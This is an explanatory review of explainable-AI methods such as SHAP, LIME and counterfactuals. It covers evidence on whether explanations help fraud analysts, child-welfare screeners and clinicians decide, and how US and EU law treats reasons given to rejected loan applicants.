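How organisations manage explanation work has changed more than how people read the charts. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Before 2022, team members typically improvised their explanations with little guidance or support. Studies since 2023 more often describe explicit goals, formal requirements and internal audits. In healthcare and finance, companies more often make explanation part of someone's job, working with domain experts. Designers and programme managers also help coordinate the work.

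This evidence comes mostly from what practitioners say about their work. The review includes 106 interview studies and only two controlled experiments, so it can show that procedures have become more common but not that people understand explanations better. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners may still misread or distrust explanations, but at least two of the four studies they cite for this are early.

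More recent interviews show a similar division between the people who build models and everyone else. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. The practitioners often used SHAP and LIME to understand their own models, but usually prepared something different for other audiences. They had trouble communicating with non-technical people and had no standard approach.

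Official policies also don't guarantee that teams will work the same way. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers and product owners at news organisations, describes earlier research by Cools at the BBC. Cools interviewed 22 people there, most of them in technical jobs, and found that teams interpreted the same commitments to explainability differently.

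In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, many of the 34 users of post-hoc methods did not know how to check an explanation, but only 17.6% of the 34 worked in industry. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed people in industry and also found problems with evaluating explanations.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), the newest observational study, suggests that experience changes how people use SHAP. In the study, 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists thought aloud while exploring data on the Titanic's passengers. Novices let the SHAP charts guide their exploration, which made them open to unexpected patterns but at risk of relying on the charts too much. Experts started with hypotheses and consulted SHAP selectively. They were more critical of it but less flexible.

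The novices then answered 80.9% of ten questions correctly, compared with 74.2% for the experts. This gap could easily be due to chance, because there were so few participants and their scores varied so much. Naqvi and colleagues think the novices remembered more because they had inspected every chart, while the experts had skimmed. Both groups scored far higher than the SHAP users in the 2024 experiment, but they had different data and questions and a researcher was watching them, so the higher scores do not show that data scientists have become better at reading SHAP.

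The study also had a problem that earlier researchers did not report. Its first call for participants, on public forums, attracted 400 people who scored highly on a test of AI knowledge. Interviews showed that most of them knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the task. The researchers started again, recruiting through universities, professional groups and personal contacts. Future online surveys of data scientists will have to check whether answers reflect participants' own understanding of an explanation or a chatbot's output.

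## How analysts, caseworkers and clinicians decide with explanations

Data scientists use explanations to examine a model, but fraud analysts, social workers and doctors have to make decisions about individual cases, such as whether to let a payment through, investigate a family or raise a dose. An explanation helps them if they decide better or faster with it than with the model's prediction alone.

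Testing whether explanations improve decisions takes an experiment with three arms. In the first, people decide without the model. In the second they see its prediction, and in the third they see the prediction and an explanation. Suppose loan officers are right about 70% of applications on their own, 80% with a prediction, and 80% with both. Without the second arm, the explanation would appear to have caused a ten-point gain that came entirely from the prediction. The first arm is needed to measure whether the model helps at all.

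Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, point to a gap in a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues. Lundberg's team asked five anaesthetists to judge, from recorded operations, which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with a model and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone, but the team did not test them with the model's predictions but no explanations.

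A study's task and participants also affect how useful its results are. Many studies ask online workers to guess a model's predictions, which people rarely have to do in their jobs. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at such guessing did not predict how well explanations helped people with a real task. They recommend testing explanations on the real task, with real data and the people who do the job, and with enough cases to detect a difference.

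### Fraud analysts at an online retailer

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran all three arms with three professional fraud analysts. A large online retailer scored payments with a variant of a random forest, and the analysts accepted or declined those the model could not classify confidently. They first reviewed 200 transactions using only the payment details and history. They then reviewed 200 with the model's score, and 900 with the score and an explanation, 300 for each of three explainers.

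The explainers were LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, which uses the older method of following a case's path down each tree. Only LIME is model-agnostic. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest scores, in red if they raised the fraud score and green if they lowered it.

| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Seconds per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
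| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |

Half of the transactions were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The score saved the analysts 15 seconds per transaction, but their accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. They were more accurate with explanations than with the score alone, though the difference could be due to chance. They were most accurate without the model, which a study comparing only the last four rows would have missed.

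The explainers often gave different reasons for the same score. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their listed features. LIME used just 34 of the model's 111 features, and one of them appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. The analysts rated LIME lower than the other two for helping them decide quickly, perhaps because a feature that appears in nearly every explanation does little to distinguish one payment from another. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies* (2023) later found that LIME's features were also a slightly worse match for those that analysts associate with fraud.

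### A stricter test with the same analysts

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, the only ones available, but made it more like the real job. Only 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, the true rate among payments sent for review, and the analysts could escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they normally would. Each arm had 500 transactions.

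The study also had two placebo arms, one that listed features at random and one that listed irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. If the analysts did as well with these as with real explanations, the content of the real ones could not be helping them.

The researchers also measured mistakes in money. They estimated that the retailer would gain $400 from a legitimate $100 purchase, including $300 from later purchases. Refusing it by mistake would cost an average of $80, because the customer might pay another way and would probably come back. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase would cost $300. They measured performance as the total cost of mistakes, as a share of what the retailer would have gained with no mistakes.

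Accuracy can be misleading when errors have such different costs. Approving all of 100 equal-sized payments, 15 of them fraudulent, would be right 85% of the time. It would also lose 15 × $300 out of a possible 85 × $400, or 13%. The analysts were less accurate than that in every arm but lost less money:

| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Revenue lost | Seconds per transaction | Escalated |
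|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| With random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

This time the score improved accuracy but had no significant effect on revenue. It also made the analysts faster, mostly because they escalated fewer payments. The researchers counted each escalation as ten extra minutes, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

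The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, revenue or the escalation rate. Analysts were significantly slower with TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy and the largest loss of revenue, although neither difference from the score alone was significant. The placebo explanations gave much the same results as the real ones.

The analysts nevertheless felt better informed with explanations. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They correctly rated the placebos as poor information, but decided about as well with them. A company that only asked its analysts for their opinions would have concluded that the explanations helped.

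Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts' expectations partly explain why the score reduced accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. People who are used to seeing mostly legitimate payments will approve too many when half are frauds, and in the first experiment the analysts missed at least 64% of the frauds in every arm. The second experiment is the better guide to the retailer's decisions because it used the real fraud rate.

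The study still has weaknesses. It had only three participants, and both experiments presented the arms in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. In the second experiment, TreeSHAP was the first explainer and the placebos came last, when the analysts may have already learned to ignore explanations. The analysts also got no feedback on their decisions, which they would have had at work. With months of use and regular feedback, they might have learned when an explanation was worth reading.

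### Checking alerts with SHAP

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) found a similar lack of benefit with many more participants. An alert is a case the model has flagged, and a person must check whether the model is right. The participants were students and others with a basic knowledge of machine learning, not professional investigators, and they saw the model's confidence score in every condition.

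In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates checked ten predictions that somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered once with the confidence score and again after seeing SHAP scores for the model's five features. Their accuracy was 59% before and 61% after. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than five percentage points. However, people who have already given an answer may be reluctant to change it.

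The second experiment avoided this problem by showing each person a case only once, either with or without SHAP. It had 57 participants, mostly graduate students, and used a model with 13 features to predict whether pupils would pass mathematics. Again, SHAP made no significant difference to accuracy or mental effort.

SHAP did change what people thought about. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw a large SHAP score for the number of absences mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with two of the 20 people without SHAP. Directing attention to a feature helps only if the feature distinguishes the model's correct alerts from its false ones. A SHAP score can't show this, because it measures how much the feature contributed to the alert, whether or not the alert was right.

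### Child-welfare screeners

US child-protection agencies received 4.3 million reports of possible abuse or neglect in 2018. They investigated 56% of the reports and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of those investigated. Screeners decide which reports to investigate, and a wrong decision either way can do great harm.

For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a model to help with this decision. The model was a lasso regression with 461 features, including the ages of the child and parents, earlier reports and court records. It estimated how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years and turned the estimate into a score from 1 to 20.

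The screeners worked in teams and spent five to ten minutes on each report. They spent most of that time on the details, then discussed the report for a minute or two before deciding. In a trial with past cases, teams that saw only the score tended to ignore it when it contradicted their own judgement. One team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it properly.

The researchers then built a program, also called Sibyl, that listed SHAP scores for each case. They tested it with 13 screeners, who found the list helpful in 91.8% of their case reviews. A page that let them change features and see how the model's score changed was helpful in only 16.4%, and nobody chose the page that ranked features for the model as a whole. The screeners also objected to a proposed page of similar past cases, because their training discourages them from deciding one case by its resemblance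 to another.

The list itself needed a lot of work:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| In the language of machine learning, a "positive" score meant more danger to the child | Called features "risk factors" and "protective factors", the screeners' own terms |
| The list included more than 400 features, many with almost no effect | Showed ten, with the rest available on request |
| A child's age appeared both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no age bands | Merged the related features and added up their scores |
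| Screeners had to interpret entries such as "child has siblings: false" | Wrote "child does not have siblings" |

These changes made the list easier to read, but they didn't help when a feature made no sense to a screener. One person saw that missing dates of birth for two parents had lowered the predicted risk, "which I can't imagine is protective". The explanation may have been faithful to the model. Perhaps families with incomplete records had less contact with the authorities, and the model had learned that their children were less often removed. A screener with a few minutes for the case can't investigate this, and has good reason to distrust the rest of the list.

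The screeners needed features they could understand more than they needed a simple formula, so it did not help them much that lasso regression counts as an interpretable model.

Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether Sibyl improved decisions. They used artificial case data to protect privacy, so there were no real outcomes to compare the decisions with. The screeners' most common reason for trusting the model was that its score agreed with their own view. The choice of participants also matters, since 12 data and social scientists in an earlier test reported relying heavily on the model in 46.4% of reviews, compared with 15.6% for the screeners.

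### Doctors who follow advice

Medical studies often measure whether doctors follow a model's advice, which is different from whether they decide correctly. Suppose a model gives good advice for 80 of 100 patients. Without explanations, doctors follow 70 of the good recommendations and 10 of the bad ones. They also choose correctly for the 10 patients whose bad recommendations they reject, so they are right for 80 patients. If explanations persuade them to follow all the advice, acceptance rises from 80% to 100%, but they are still right for 80 patients.

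Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured how different kinds of information influenced the doses that 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed. Each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients with sepsis described on a computer. The doctors saw the patient's details either alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose recommended by an AI system, or that recommendation with a list of the most important features.

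Without an explanation, the AI's recommendation shifted the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour from the doses doctors chose on their own. With an explanation, it shifted the dose by 85 millilitres an hour. The shift in the vasopressor dose was the same with and without the explanation. Decisions took about 80 seconds in every arm.

Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. A model may have found a real pattern that doctors don't know about, but unfamiliar patterns are the hardest to justify with a list of features. Alternatively, the recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion.

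In the experiment, the doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice, so opinions are a poor substitute for observing decisions. The experiment can't show whether the doctors prescribed better doses, because experts don't agree on the best treatment for sepsis.

Many medical papers still rely on clinicians' opinions of explanations. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in a model that classifies heartbeats. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026) reports that five clinicians rated SHAP well, but sensibly warns that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit.

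Experiments on diagnosis can measure accuracy by checking answers against a known diagnosis. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a three-arm experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. Of the decisions the surgeons changed because of the heat maps, 31% were wrong. The heat maps came from SmoothGrad, which uses the network's gradients. Most heat maps for medical images also depend on the network's internals, so these studies are only indirect evidence about model-agnostic methods.

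### Cases where explanations helped

The best recent example of a benefit comes from diabetes care. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) added explanations to a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients (*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*). With the system's help, junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately, senior clinicians changed little, and both groups became more confident.

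The explainer extends KernelSHAP in two ways. It scores pairs of features as well as single ones, so it can show that two features matter together. It also adds a penalty to the regression for scores that break medical rules. In simplified form, the explainer looks for the scores that minimise

weighted error in matching the model's outputs + λ × violation of the medical rules

The rules covered, for example, how changes in blood glucose and other diabetes drugs should affect the dose. The number λ sets how much weight the rules get. Three specialists repeatedly reviewed the explanations, and the engineers revised the rules each time, until the specialists agreed that the results made medical sense.

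Constraining explanations by the rules addresses the complaint that they look implausible, but it may also hide the network's mistakes. Suppose the network wrongly recommends less insulin when a patient's glucose rises. An ordinary explanation could reveal the error, while a constrained one might show the relationship doctors expect. The larger λ is, the more the explanation describes good medical practice instead of the network. The system also recommends a dose, so the improvement counts as evidence for the explanations only if the comparison group saw the same recommendation.

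Less experienced people may benefit more in other areas too. Nagendran and colleagues describe a chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations improved accuracy among doctors who were not specialists in the task, but not among specialists. This makes sense if explanations show novices where to look, which experts already know. The people who benefit most may therefore also be the least able to recognise a bad explanation.

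*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 57 studies, including one that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at following the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones. But the review also lists this study among three that found signs of over-reliance or similar biases, so explanations can improve decisions on average and still mislead people in some cases.

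### Unfamiliar scores and unavailable actions

Doctors can have as much trouble understanding the scores as data scientists do. In the interview study *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff liked SHAP charts and found them quick to read, but some did not understand the units until somebody explained them, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Participants also asked for the normal range of each measurement. Doctors usually compare a test result with what is normal for a healthy person, whereas SHAP compares a patient with the background data, which may consist of other sick patients.

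The format of an explanation may affect people more than the method that produced it. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), medical students and members of the public preferred a simpler method to SHAP, but the preference seemed to come mostly from seeing text instead of a chart.

Even a reader who understands the scores may not know what to do next. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (2026) discusses models that predict dangerously low blood pressure after a patient receives an anaesthetic. In one study of 20,309 patients, the main features included blood pressure beforehand, the dose of the anaesthetic propofol and the use of beta-blockers, a type of heart drug. An anaesthetist can change the propofol dose, so its score is a useful prompt, but it doesn't show how much a smaller dose would lower the risk. The review treats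 such findings as guides to clinical reasoning rather than instructions for treatment.

The child-welfare screeners faced the same limit. Some wanted to know what could change to reduce a child's risk, but the model had learned correlations, which don't show what would reduce that risk. They also worried that colleagues would treat the page where users could change features as advice about the family.

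Limited time makes explanations harder to use. The fraud analysts took about a minute per payment, so reading six more lines and checking them against the payment details added substantially to that time. One analyst stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked much faster as a result. Another checked them carefully and expected to speed up only after learning to trust them. The analysts suggested using the scores to rearrange the screen so that the important details of a payment appeared together in one window. This could save time even if nobody read the scores, though Amarasinghe and colleagues did not test it.

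### Relying on wrong advice

Over-reliance means following a model's wrong advice. People often hope that explanations will prevent this by exposing the model's mistakes. For example, a doctor who sees that a recommendation depends on an irrelevant test result should be more willing to reject it. But an explanation can also make bad advice more convincing.

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021) used descriptions of patients who needed an antidepressant to test how recommendations and explanations affect clinicians' choices. Five specialists first judged which drugs were good and bad choices. Clinicians then saw no recommendation, a correct one or a deliberately poor one, combined with different forms of explanation. According to Nagendran and colleagues, the explanations did not prevent the poor recommendations from misleading clinicians.

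Other experiments had similar results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see a model's internal workings were worse at spotting its mistakes on unusual cases (cited in Weerts and colleagues). Buçinca and colleagues found that the explanations people considered most useful also led them to trust the model wrongly (cited in Balagopalan and colleagues). The review of 57 medical studies found that over-reliance was a particular problem when explanations were very reassuring or when clinicians were short of time.

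Wrong AI advice is harmful even without an explanation. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists classified images first alone and then with AI advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by three percentage points, and incorrect advice lowered it by seven. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), doctors treating simulated patients changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's recommendation, and they sometimes accepted unsafe doses. Doctors whose first prescriptions were furthest from the average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe doses, so it is hard to predict who needs protecting.

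*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), another review, found that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI and the correctness of its advice had more consistent effects than explanations. Only five of the studies it covered measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together, so researchers often can't tell why an explanation helped or failed. A hospital can test whether explanations protect its patients by including wrong recommendations and counting how often doctors reject them with and without an explanation.

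## Turning scores into reasons for rejected loan applicants

A rejected applicant usually receives a letter with a few short reasons instead of a chart of feature scores. Lenders often call these reason codes, because each one corresponds to a numbered phrase in a standard list. The applicant can't open the case file or rerun the model, so an error in turning scores into reasons may never be noticed.

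### From eight scores to four reasons

Suppose a bank rejects anyone whose predicted default risk is above 30%. Its model adds up a separate effect for each feature and predicts a 51% risk for one applicant. SHAP scores depend on whom the applicant is compared with, so the bank must first choose a comparison group. It could use all applicants, whose average predicted risk is 20%, or only those who narrowly passed, whose average is 29%.

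| Feature | Score against all applicants | Score against those who narrowly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, bank's records | +5 | +2 |
| Missed payments, credit bureau | +4 | +1 |
| Credit utilisation | +8 | +7 |
| Income | +6 | +6 |
| Spending pattern | +5 | +4 |
| Time at address | +4 | +2 |
| Loan size | +1 | +2 |
| Years in current job | −2 | −2 |
| Total | +31 | +22 |

The next step is to merge features that a reader would regard as the same thing. When the applicant is compared with all applicants, utilisation has the highest single score, but the two missed-payment scores add up to 9, so missed payments rank first. When the applicant is compared only with those who narrowly passed, the two scores add up to 3, and missed payments rank fourth, behind utilisation, income and spending pattern. Many people who narrowly pass have missed payments themselves, so this feature distinguishes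 the applicant from them less. A letter with two reasons would mention missed payments under the first comparison but not the second.

Adding scores is exact for this model because its features don't interact. When features do interact, treating the merged features as a single player in Shapley's game gives a slightly different answer. In the earlier three-feature example, the separate scores for missed payments and utilisation add up to 44.7 points, but the two score 44 as a single player. That difference is small, but it could reorder two nearly tied reasons.

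The bank then drops features that lowered the risk, such as years in current job, since they can't be reasons for a refusal. Spending pattern is harder to deal with if a neural network computes it from a year of bank transactions and nobody at the bank can say what a high value means. Leaving it out would make the letter easier to write, but would omit the third or fourth most important reason for the refusal. The bank could trace the number back to particular kinds of transaction, or stop using it. It is better to screen features for this problem before training the model than after the first letters go out.

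Finally, the bank ranks the remaining features and replaces each feature name with a phrase. If it uses a sampling explainer on a more complex model, a one-point gap like the one between missed payments and utilisation may be within the sampling noise. The bank can rerun close cases with more coalitions before deciding which reason to list first.

### What American lenders must disclose

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for some. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history, which gives examples of useful reasons, such as a short residence in the area or a recent change of job. A lender can't satisfy the rule by writing that the applicant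 failed to reach its qualifying score.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explains the notice rules in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons it gives for a rejection must accurately describe factors it considered or scored. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

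A lender that uses a scoring system may not omit any factor that was a principal reason for the rejection, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. A bank therefore can't leave out a principal reason such as spending pattern just because it is awkward to explain. But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, so a lawful letter may tell the applicant very little.

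The CFPB accepts both comparison groups in the table. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or below the average for all applicants. The CFPB also accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar to either of these.

This guidance fits a traditional scorecard, which assigns separate points to each factor. Subtracting the group's average points for each factor from the applicant's gives the same ranking as SHAP with that group as background data. Boosted trees with interactions don't assign separate points for income or missed payments, so there is no obvious result that a new method's output should be similar to. The commentary also doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect, how to fill in missing features, or how much sampling noise is tolerable.

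An explainer such as SHAP also covers only part of some decisions, because it can't supply a loan officer's reasons. If an application passes the scoring stage and the officer then refuses it, the reasons have to come from the officer's assessment. If the score falls in a grey area and the officer's assessment leads to a refusal, the reasons have to come from both the score and the assessment.

Applicants may also receive a second list. When a lender uses a credit score in refusing someone, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. Those factors explain the credit score, and the CFPB doesn't accept them as a substitute for the reasons behind the lender's own decision. The two lists may differ, which could confuse applicants.

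### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once gave more direct guidance on complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. A second circular, 2023-03, told lenders not to choose the closest phrase from a sample form if that phrase didn't reflect the actual reason.

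Neither circular is in force as of December 2026. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day while it reviewed its guidance, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final.

The withdrawal did not change Regulation B. Lenders must still give accurate, specific reasons, whatever kind of model they use, but they no longer have the regulator's explicit warning about post-hoc methods. The danger that the second circular addressed also remains, because a lender using a model with hundreds of features can easily reject someone for a reason that isn't on the checklist of common reasons in the regulation's sample notices. A note to the Federal Reserve's parallel text, reproduced by CustomsMobile,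 describes such forms as illustrative and possibly unsuitable for some lenders.

### The European right to an explanation

In European law, the question falls under data protection. The main ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union issued in 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The company also told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal.

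The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. An Austrian court asked what that phrase required. Its expert had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value.

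The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let them understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The complexity of a company's system doesn't excuse it from this duty.

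The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. An ordinary list of SHAP scores doesn't contain this information. But the Court did not require any particular method, or decide how closely an approximate explanation must match the model.

Companies can't use trade secrecy to refuse all explanation. They must give the information they consider protected to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that, as a general rule, deny access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

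The EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask an organisation that uses certain high-risk AI systems to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

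Article 86 covers decisions based on an AI system's output, so it can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc therefore expects it to matter mainly for people the GDPR right doesn't cover.

A refused borrower probably can't use the right in Article 86 before December 2027. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, but the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 to delay until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit models and similar systems as high-risk. In slides on an earlier version of the amendment, the Council of the EU explained that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, even though Article 86 may already apply.

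Some borrowers may have to wait longer, because the amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use by that date only if the systems' designs later change significantly. Read literally, this would exempt a bank that keeps an old credit model unchanged. Article 86 also doesn't define "main elements" or specify an explanation method. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Accurate reasons would fail that test if they were too vague to dispute.

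### Do the tools deliver?

FinRegLab, an American research non-profit, worked with Stanford researchers to test whether explanation tools could help lenders meet such duties. Their report, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), covered tools from seven companies and open-source tools. The researchers applied them to credit-card underwriting models ranging from logistic regression to more complex machine learning. They examined whether the tools identified features that drove the predictions, whether different tools agreed, and whether the results were useful for compliance.

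Some tools reliably identified important features, even for complex models. But quality varied, and no tool was best at every task, so a lender has to test its own combination of model and tool. Even a tool that identifies the features affecting a prediction well for both comparison groups in the table above could still produce a different leading reason for each.

In *Credit where credit is due*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran an online experiment that showed consumers different kinds of explanation and tested whether they could spot errors in credit decisions made with the help of an algorithm. Some errors came from incorrect data about the applicant, and others from flaws in the algorithm's logic.

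The kind of explanation significantly affected how well people judged the decisions, but the effect depended on the type of error, in a way the researchers hadn't expected. So a lender can't assume that more detail will help customers find mistakes. It could test its own letters by planting both types of error in sample decisions and counting how many readers notice them.

### Searching for a different decision

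A counterfactual explanation answers the question that the European judges raised: what would have had to be different? Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the standard method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The program searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f is the model and y is the prediction the applicant needs. The first part penalises altered applications whose predictions are far from y, and the second penalises large changes to x. The program raises λ until the prediction is close enough to y.

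To compare changes in pounds with changes in missed payments, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's spread in the data, then add up the results. The spread is the median distance of the feature's values from their median. This distance measure tends to favour explanations that change only a few features.

Consider a model that calculates percentage risk as

50 − income in £1,000s + 8 × missed payments + 2 × loan size in £1,000s

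An applicant with an income of £26,000 and two missed payments asks for £10,000. The predicted risk is 60%, and the bank lends only at 50% or below. Suppose the typical spread is one for missed payments and £3,000 for loan size. The nearest change then depends on the spread of incomes:

| Change that brings the risk to 50% | Distance if incomes' spread is £10,000 | Distance if it is £5,000 |
|---|---|---|
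| Earn £10,000 more | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| One fewer missed payment and £2,000 more income | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| One fewer missed payment and a loan £1,000 smaller | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Borrow £5,000 less | 1.67 | 1.67 |

With the wider spread, the program recommends earning £36,000, a pay rise of 38%. With the narrower one, it recommends having missed one fewer payment and borrowing slightly less. Most people could not use the first recommendation, and the second is impossible, at least for now. Both correctly solve the optimisation problem, because it minimises distance in the data, which is a poor measure of how hard a change is for a person.

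### Changes an applicant can make

Constraints remove such answers. If the bank tells the program not to change income or past missed payments, the only remaining solution is a loan of £5,000, which the bank could offer immediately. If the model counts only missed payments from the past two years, the bank could also allow that number to fall with time and tell the applicant when the older missed payment will stop counting.

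Researchers use the term "recourse" for a set of changes that a person can make. The method in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) searches only among allowed actions and can prove when none of them would lead to approval. Such a proof matters because some applicants have no recourse, and a rejection letter should not imply otherwise. The proof requires a linear model and access to its weights.

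For a rented model, the program has to try altered applications and collect the model's predictions. The usual shortcut, following the gradient, doesn't work for boosted trees. The search may take many model calls, and it may find nothing even when a solution exists.

Somebody also has to write the constraints, such as how much an applicant's income can rise in six months. Another year at the same address makes the applicant a year older, so those two features must change together. If the bank gets the constraints wrong, the suggested application may describe a person who can't exist. Even a feasible change may affect other features, and the program's prediction will be wrong if the altered application leaves out those effects.

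Advice can go out of date too. If the bank retrains its model during the year an applicant spends following the advice, it may still refuse them. The bank could promise to honour the stated conditions for a fixed period, but it would then carry the risk that its old model was wrong.

### Reasons and changes compared

Ranked reasons and counterfactuals can point to different features. In the last example, if the average applicant also asks for £10,000, loan size gets a SHAP score of zero. It would not appear among the reasons for the refusal, even though it is the only thing the applicant can change today. Missed payments would probably rank high, but the applicant can't undo them.

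The difference also affects which rules an explanation satisfies. A letter that said only "we would have lent you £5,000" would give the kind of information the European court suggested. It would not be enough for a refusal in the United States, because it omits the principal reasons. A list reading "missed payments, income" could satisfy the American rule, but it doesn't show how much either would have to change.

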